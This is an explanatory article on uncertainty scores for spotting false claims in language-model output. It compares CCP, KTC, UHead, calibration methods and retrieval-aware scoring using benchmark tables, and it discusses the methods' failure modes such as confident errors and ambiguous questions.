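For the benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues repeated the biography test with GPT-4 labelling the claims. Its labels agreed with human ones on 98% of a small English sample, whereas FactScore's had agreed on 77%. The table also gives PR-AUC, which is roughly the share of highlighted claims that are false, averaged over thresholds. Random highlighting would give a PR-AUC equal to the share of all claims that are false.

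| Model and language | False claims | Sequence probability, ROC-AUC | CCP, ROC-AUC | CCP, PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English | 20.5% | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Jais 13B, English | 16.7% | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | 17.4% | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Vikhr 7B, Russian | 58.6% | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Yi 6B, Chinese | 20.0% | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.25 |

CCP came first everywhere except in Chinese, where it tied with P(True), the model's judgement of its own claims. Mistral's result is higher than in 2024, probably partly because the labels were more accurate. But a PR-AUC of 0.46 means that, on average, more than half of the highlighted claims would be true.

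Among work from outside Panov's group, *MUCH* gives the most useful account of what a reader would see. CCP had the best ROC-AUC, 0.772, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for the other scores. But with the threshold set so that 80% of highlighted claims are false, CCP finds only 23.5% of the false claims. Whether that is the "significant number" Panov hoped to mark depends on the use. The result may also slightly overstate CCP's performance, because Dentan and colleagues dropped every answer on which their two automatic labellers disagreed, and those answers probably contained the harder claims.

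Reported running times also differ. Fadeeva and colleagues found that CCP added only 3–8%, but they left out the time for splitting and matching claims. In *MUCH*, CCP added 124% to the generation time even with the fast rule-based splitter. The two studies used different hardware and text lengths, so an operator would have to measure the added time on their own system.

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) proposes KTC, a score that takes less computation than CCP. It replaces the inference model with word counts from Wikipedia. Tokens such as "699" and "499" tend to appear beside the same neighbours, which suggests that they are rival values for the same thing. KTC is high only when the language model spreads its probability over several tokens and those tokens are rivals. Across 16 open models, CCP had a slightly higher overall ROC-AUC, but KTC was more accurate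 on the most suspicious claims. Up to the point where each method had found 20% of the false claims, 78% of KTC's flags were correct on average, compared with 69% of CCP's. KTC added 5.6% to the generation time on an ordinary processor, while comparable versions of CCP added 46% on a graphics processor.

CCP can also do much worse. *IUQ* reports a ROC-AUC of 0.62 to 0.68 for it in one set of results and 0.51 to 0.56 in another, which is close to guessing. CCP has no clear advantage on whole answers either, with a mean PRR of 0.336 in Panov's slides, slightly below 0.350 for sequence probability. CCP remains a reasonable default for claims when there are no labelled errors to train a detector on.

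### A good ranking can still give misleading percentages

Highlighting requires only that false claims tend to score higher than true ones. But a reader who sees "82%" beside a claim will expect about 82 of every 100 claims with that number to be true. Scores with this property are calibrated, and raw CCP scores are not meant to be. In examples from the 2024 paper, "Tiger Woods is a professional golfer" has an uncertainty of 0.276, while "Van Gogh was a pastor", which human annotators marked false, has 0.141. Read as percentages, these scores would mean a 28% chance that the Woods claim is false and a 14% chance that the Van Gogh claim is.

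Scores can rank claims well and still be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose a model makes 100 claims. A scoring method puts 50 in a confident group, where 45 are true, and 50 in a doubtful group, where 20 are true. The table compares three ways of labelling them.

| Label | Confident group (90% true) | Doubtful group (40% true) | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 99% | 90% | 0.77 |
| Calibrated | 90% | 40% | 0.77 |
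| Same for all | 65% | 65% | 0.50 |

The raw labels rank the claims about as well as CCP did in *MUCH*, but a reader who trusted a label of 90% would be wrong 60% of the time. The calibrated labels correct this without changing the order. Labelling every claim 65% is also perfectly calibrated, since 65 of the 100 claims are true, but it doesn't help the reader choose which to check.

### Turning a raw score into a confidence

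Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't calibrate them. Vashurin and colleagues tested two simple rescaling methods. Linear scaling stretches the scores to fit the range, and quantile scaling uses the share of earlier answers that were more uncertain. Neither takes into account whether the earlier answers were good. An answer could get a quantile confidence of 0.8 even if every earlier answer had been wrong.

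Their two alternatives, both called performance-calibrated confidence (PCC), do use it. Each needs a calibration set of answers with known uncertainty and known quality.

Binned PCC divides the calibration set into groups by uncertainty. A new answer's confidence is the average quality of the group it falls into. Suppose three equal groups, from least to most uncertain, have average qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. An answer in the most uncertain group would get a higher confidence than one in the middle group, which reverses their order. All answers within a group get the same confidence, so it no longer ranks them.

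Isotonic PCC fits a curve of straight segments through the same data, with the constraint that confidence can't rise as uncertainty rises. In the example, it would give the two out-of-order groups their average confidence of 0.55 and then connect the points. The constraint preserves the ranking of the answers.

In the tests, both PCC methods predicted answer quality more accurately than linear or quantile scaling did for almost every uncertainty score. Isotonic PCC also barely changed the ranking. It changed PRR by at most 0.001 for every score but one, which lost 0.031. Binning lowered PRR by 0.375 for the score that counts the different meanings among the samples, but raised it by 0.784 for P(True). P(True) had probably been ranking many answers in the wrong order, which binning can correct but isotonic PCC, by design, cannot. Vashurin and colleagues recommend the isotonic version for confidence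 values that people will read.

The calibration tests are limited as a guide to the Curie example because they scored whole answers, not single claims, and measured quality with AlignScore. AlignScore is a model's rating of how well an answer agrees with a reference text, so a confidence of 0.8 predicted a rating of 0.8, not an 80% chance of being true. To estimate the percentage chance that a claim is true, an operator would need a set of claims labelled true or false, drawn from the kind of text the system will write.

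### Does calibration matter for fact-checking?

Fadeeva and colleagues didn't calibrate CCP. They argue that calibration "on its own" gives no information about how well a score works for fact-checking, and add that anyone could calibrate CCP afterwards. The benchmark, which shares several authors with their paper, including Panov, treats calibration as worth measuring and improving. The two positions are compatible because a program that highlights claims needs a good ranking and a sensible threshold, while a person who reads a percentage needs it to be right. In the example, the "same for all" labels are calibrated but don't rank the claims, and the raw labels rank them but aren't calibrated, so neither property can replace the other.

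*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) describes a real version of the "same for all" case. Many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all their probability on one option, whether or not it is right, so their confidence hardly varies. If that confidence happens to match the model's average accuracy, the usual measure of calibration error is low even though the scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

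They also tested four confidence methods on 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions. Stated confidence was badly calibrated, and so was CCP multiplied over the whole answer. Length alone would lower a CCP score, because five words with a value of 0.99 each multiply to 95%, while 500 such words multiply to less than 1%, which is another reason to score short claims. The only well-calibrated method was agreement on the final answer across ten samples, which suits a question with one final answer better than a biography.

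Calibration would also show how weak some rankings are. In the 2024 biographies, about 89% of GPT-3.5-turbo's claims were true and CCP's ROC-AUC was only 0.58, so calibrated confidences for most claims would have to be close to 89%. A gap as wide as the one on Panov's slide, 0.18 against 0.82, would be justified only if the underlying score separated true claims from false ones much better than CCP did there.

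## When do uncertainty scores fail?

An uncertainty score can catch an error only if the model shows some sign of uncertainty. In Panov's slides, "Toronto", a wrong answer for the capital of Canada, gets a high uncertainty score, which flags the error. But if a model has thoroughly learned that wrong answer, it could give "Toronto" a probability of 97%, and ten extra samples could all be "Toronto" too. Scores based on that probability or on agreement between the samples would then be low and miss the error.

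| Score | Uncertainty of "Toronto" |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability | −ln 0.97 = 0.03 |
| Agreement between samples | 0 |
| CoCoA, the product of the two | 0.03 × 0 = 0 |
| CCP | at most 0.03 |

With Panov's example threshold of 0.3, the user would see the answer whichever score the operator chose. Calibration wouldn't help either, because if 95% of answers with such low scores are right, a well-calibrated system would show "95%" beside "Toronto".

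### Confident errors

When they introduced CCP, Fadeeva, Panov and their colleagues warned that the method is "not bullet-proof" because it "only reflects the internal model state". It is of little use for events after the model's training data ends. For example, a model might confidently name a prime minister who has since left office. The training data may also contain falsehoods, and variations in the prompt can trick the method. They add that highlighting an error doesn't remove it, and that deleting the doubtful words could leave incoherent sentences.

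The effect of prompts is the easiest of these to measure. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) began with trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly over six attempts. They then put a harmless-looking passage before each question, such as a request from a child for help with a school project, and collected the questions the model now got wrong. For each model, they chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers had certainty scores above that threshold.

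That range needs some care because any imperfect threshold lets some errors through. For the base version of Mistral 7B, the threshold was a probability of only 0.5 for the first token of the answer, which is hardly certainty. The chat version is more worrying, since about 20% of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or higher. The experiment also excluded questions whose answers the model had never learned, so it doesn't show how common confident errors are overall. The models date from 2024, and the largest, with 27 billion parameters, was at least as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter model from the same family, so size alone didn't help in that comparison.

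Simhi and colleagues repeated the test with a different introduction, a story about two students taking an exam. For Mistral's chat model on TriviaQA, 36% of the confident errors that occurred with either introduction occurred with both, against 8% expected by chance, so the errors are not just noise. But most occurred with only one introduction, so an operator could probably catch some by rewording the question instead of sampling the same prompt again. *HACK* (2025) distinguishes errors on questions that the model answers correctly when asked directly from errors on questions that it always fails. Rewording is unlikely to help if the model fails even the direct question.

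### Unfamiliar inputs

Confidence can also be misplaced because the input is unlike anything in the training data. In the abstract that MBZUAI published for his 2022 talk, Panov called such overconfidence "unacceptable" in many applications. His 2025 slides trace part of the problem to softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores z into probabilities:

P(option i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

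A classifier's probabilities always add up to one, so a classifier trained only on cats and dogs must divide 100% between "cat" and "dog" even when the picture shows a lorry. If the raw scores are 4 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", it gives "dog" 98%, just as it would for a real dog with the same scores. The probabilities leave out epistemic uncertainty, which here comes from having no lorries in the training data. A language model can also write "I don't know", but the formula for the probabilities doesn't make it do so.

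Panov suggests that unusual behaviour might be easier to see before the softmax, in the hidden states. These are the lists of numbers h that each layer computes as it processes a text. The operator collects hidden states for a set of reference texts and calculates their average μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. A new input then gets the score

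U_MD(x) = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference texts vary little. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, uncorrelated and both averaging 0, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An input at (2, 0) would score 1 and an input at (0, 2) would score 16, although both are the same Euclidean distance from the average.

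Density-based scores need a suitable reference set because they measure how far a text is from that set. Fadeeva and colleagues say that fitting these scores requires the model's training data, which is a problem for most general-purpose models. An operator can use texts from their own application instead, but the score then measures distance from those texts, not from the training data.

Density scores have performed poorly on language models. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks and three open chat models. The Mahalanobis distance was among the five worst scores in ten of the twelve combinations of task and model. They suggest that a hallucinated answer need not look unusual, since it comes from the same model as the correct ones. But they fitted the density scores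 on examples from the same dataset they used for testing, so there were few unfamiliar inputs to find. The result is a good reason not to use these scores as general error detectors, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can recognise a question from an unfamiliar field.

### Detectors trained on labelled errors

Another approach is to collect examples of a model's errors and train a second, much smaller model to recognise them. On his slide about such detectors, Panov writes, "Let's bypass all UQ challenges by learning from the data!" Unlike an outside fact-checker, the detector uses the first model's internal signals as well as its text.

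The strongest detector for single claims in Panov's tables is UHead. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) developed it without him in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, though several of them are his regular co-authors. For each token, UHead takes the attention weights to the few tokens before it and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. A small transformer with about 10 million parameters turns these into one score per claim, and the language model stays unchanged. To get training data, the researchers had the model write up to 3,300 biographies and used GPT-4o to split them into claims and label each one. This cost about $100 per model.

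The table gives PR-AUC for Mistral 7B. The trained detectors had seen only English biographies. SAPLMA is an older one that reads hidden states.

| Topic | False claims (random score) | CCP, no training | SAPLMA | UHead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
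| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

UHead beat CCP on every topic and also generalized to other languages. With Gemma 2 9B, UHead scored 0.44 on German biographies and 0.58 on Russian ones, while CCP scored 0.31 and 0.49.

Detectors seem less prone to overfitting when they are trained on attention weights instead of hidden states. In MBZUAI's *Truth from uncertainty* (2025), Shelmanov explains that a detector trained on hidden states tends to memorise which topics the model handles well. In the experiments, detectors that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while those that used attention sometimes hadn't after ten.

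These are fairly mild changes of subject, though. In every test, the model writes an encyclopedia-style description of something famous. GPT-4o also labelled both the training claims and the test claims, so a detector may score higher partly by learning GPT-4o's labelling patterns. Panov's third table covers a change of task, and its results are much less encouraging. Detectors trained on question answering had to rank summaries and translations. The table gives PRR for three of the six detectors.

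| Score | Dialogue summaries | News summaries | Translation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, no training | 0.298 | 0.157 | 0.569 | 0.342 |
| MIND | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.174 | 0.099 |
| TAD | 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.234 | 0.091 |
| SAPLMA | 0.045 | 0.021 | −0.250 | −0.061 |

MIND was the best of the six, but it scored less than a third as high as plain sequence probability, which needs no training. SAPLMA did worse than chance on translation, so an operator who followed its scores would have tended to withhold the better translations. Using attention weights didn't solve the problem, since TAD relies on them too. UHead isn't in this table, and its success on new topics doesn't show that it would work on a new task.

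Panov rightly concludes that "you cannot train on QA and expect generalization to MT" (machine translation). His decision chart should include this warning, because the labelled errors need to come from the task the system will perform.

### Does uncertainty track hallucination at all?

One of Panov's slides has the title "Uncertainty as a universal hallucination detector". Agnimo and colleagues conclude that their results argue against treating any uncertainty score that way. Their four tasks cover different failures:

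- adding things that a supplied document doesn't support;
- giving wrong short answers to factual questions;
- writing long answers with too few supported facts;
- accepting a question about something that doesn't exist.

The ranking of uncertainty scores depended mostly on the task. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Across different tasks with the same model, τ averaged only 0.09 to 0.13, while across different models on the same task it was between 0.30 and 0.71. An operator who finds the best score for short questions therefore learns almost nothing about which one to use for summaries.

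Most scores did reasonably well on short factual questions but badly on faithfulness to a document. For Llama 2 13B, the length of an answer predicted unfaithfulness better (ROC-AUC 0.75) than any uncertainty score did (at most 0.69). Hallucinations appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of answers and 85% of the longest fifth. Among answers of similar length, CCP and sequence probability still worked for Mistral 7B but were near or below chance for both Llama models.

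The faithfulness task is a harsh test of uncertainty scores because it counts a true statement as a hallucination if the document doesn't support it. A model can be sure of such a statement and be right. The three models are also old and small. The human-labelled dataset covers only six models, and the researchers kept the three small ones with open weights, whose token probabilities they could access. CCP and a version of CoCoA, both from Panov's group, offered the best compromise between average performance and consistency across the twelve combinations. They are sensible methods to try first, but the operator still has to test them on the intended task.

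### Ambiguous questions

A model can also be uncertain because a question has more than one acceptable answer. For example, "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" can be answered with 256 (the total) or 21 (where the difficulty stops rising). In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026), a predictor based on semantic entropy gave this question a 73.8% chance of a wrong answer. More generally, the paper found that uncertainty tracked errors closely on clear questions, but on highly ambiguous ones the error rate was similar whether uncertainty was low or high.

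They propose estimating how ambiguous each question is and using that estimate to help predict errors. They tested six uncertainty scores with five models, training a small network to predict errors from each score. In one version, a second network estimates the probability that the question is ambiguous, and the system uses that probability to blend two error predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones. The table shows PRR for Qwen3-14B. More than half the questions in the AmbigQA dataset are ambiguous, compared with about 16% in TriviaQA.

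| Dataset and score | Score alone | With ambiguity labels | With predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA, CoCoA | 0.538 | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA, CoCoA | 0.753 | 0.752 | 0.773 |
| TriviaQA, mutual information | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |

Predicted ambiguity helped every time, but it is odd that a prediction should help more than the label it is meant to predict. Staliūnaitė and colleagues think this is because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label, which may be part of the reason. But in the last row the labels had no effect and the predictions nearly tripled PRR, which suggests that the ambiguity network was also detecting direct signs of error. TriviaQA's labels are also noisy because they came from another language model. The evidence that the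 scores were missing ambiguity itself is therefore weaker than the last column suggests, and CoCoA gained little in any case.

The broader hope is to separate epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty, since the epistemic kind should be the better warning of a hallucination. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the standard way to do this for classifiers, which is to compare many plausible versions of the same network:

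total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each version + disagreement between versions

The average uncertainty within versions is the aleatoric part, and the disagreement between versions is the epistemic part. If two versions each give 50% to "256" and 50% to "21", both treat the question as having two answers, so the epistemic part is zero. If one gives 100% to "256" and the other gives 100% to "21", all the uncertainty is epistemic. Samples pooled from both versions would be half "256" and half "21" in either case, so the operator has to compare the versions individually to tell the two cases apart.

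Training several large language models to compare them would be very expensive, so the mutual information score in the table uses only one. It is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty by asking the model the same question repeatedly and showing it its earlier answers. On AmbigQA, where the score should have an advantage, its PRR was 0.014, practically random. Even a score that isolated epistemic uncertainty perfectly wouldn't flag "Toronto" if every version of the model had learned the same mistake.

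### Giving the model documents

Retrieval, the focus of the 2026 tutorial by Panov, Shelmanov and colleagues, addresses that problem more directly. If the system finds a page on Canada and adds it to the prompt, the model will probably write "Ottawa". But retrieval also changes what the uncertainty scores mean, because the model becomes more confident in whatever the documents state, true or not.

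Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, with Panov as last author, propose a method called FRANQ. It splits the question of whether a claim is true into two cases:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(not supported) × P(true if not supported)

A claim counts as "supported" if the documents entail it, and FRANQ uses a separate model to check this. For long answers, FRANQ scores a supported claim by its token probabilities. For an unsupported claim, it removes the documents and recalculates the probability of the same words, to estimate how likely the claim is given only what the model learned in training. It then calibrates both scores on labelled examples.

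On short questions, FRANQ's main version had a mean PRR of 0.541 for Llama 3B, compared with 0.525 for the best ordinary score. Its lead was similarly small for the three other models, between 0.008 and 0.022. On long answers, its PR-AUC was between 0.08 and 0.17, so most of the claims it flagged would have been true. An ordinary score had a higher PR-AUC for two of the four models.

The researchers also had GPT-4o insert plausible false facts into half the retrieved passages. FRANQ still had the highest PRR, at 0.478 against 0.447 for semantic entropy. But for this test they changed FRANQ to score supported claims using the model's memory, because that worked best on corrupted documents. An operator usually wouldn't know in advance that the documents were corrupt.

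FRANQ can miss confident errors because it treats claims that the documents contradict the same way as claims they don't mention. Suppose the retrieved page names Ottawa, but the model writes "Toronto", and the probability that the page supports this is 0.02. FRANQ then relies almost entirely on the model's memory. If the probability based on memory is 0.97, it contributes 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.95, to the score before calibration. The claim therefore looks almost certainly true even though the correct answer is on the page. Calibration would lower the score if the model's unsupported claims were often false, but checking for contradictions would be a better safeguard.

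### Sending doubtful claims to a fact-checker

Uncertainty scores and external checks can also work together, as MBZUAI's article on UHead suggests. Looking up only the claims with high uncertainty takes the least work. Fadeeva and colleagues describe an earlier system, by Varshney and colleagues (2023), that does this.

Checking only the uncertain claims saves searches but misses confident errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and 30 of those 100 have low uncertainty, a share within the range that Simhi and colleagues found. Even a perfect fact-checker would then find at most 70 errors. "Toronto", with an uncertainty of 0.03, would be among the last claims to be checked.

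The operator can reduce the risk by also checking a random sample of the confident claims. If 700 of the 1,000 claims are confident and 30 of those are false, checking 100 at random would turn up about four errors. Most of the 30 would still get through, but the operator could roughly estimate how many. Where a single confident error is dangerous, as with drug doses, checking every claim regardless of its score would be safer.
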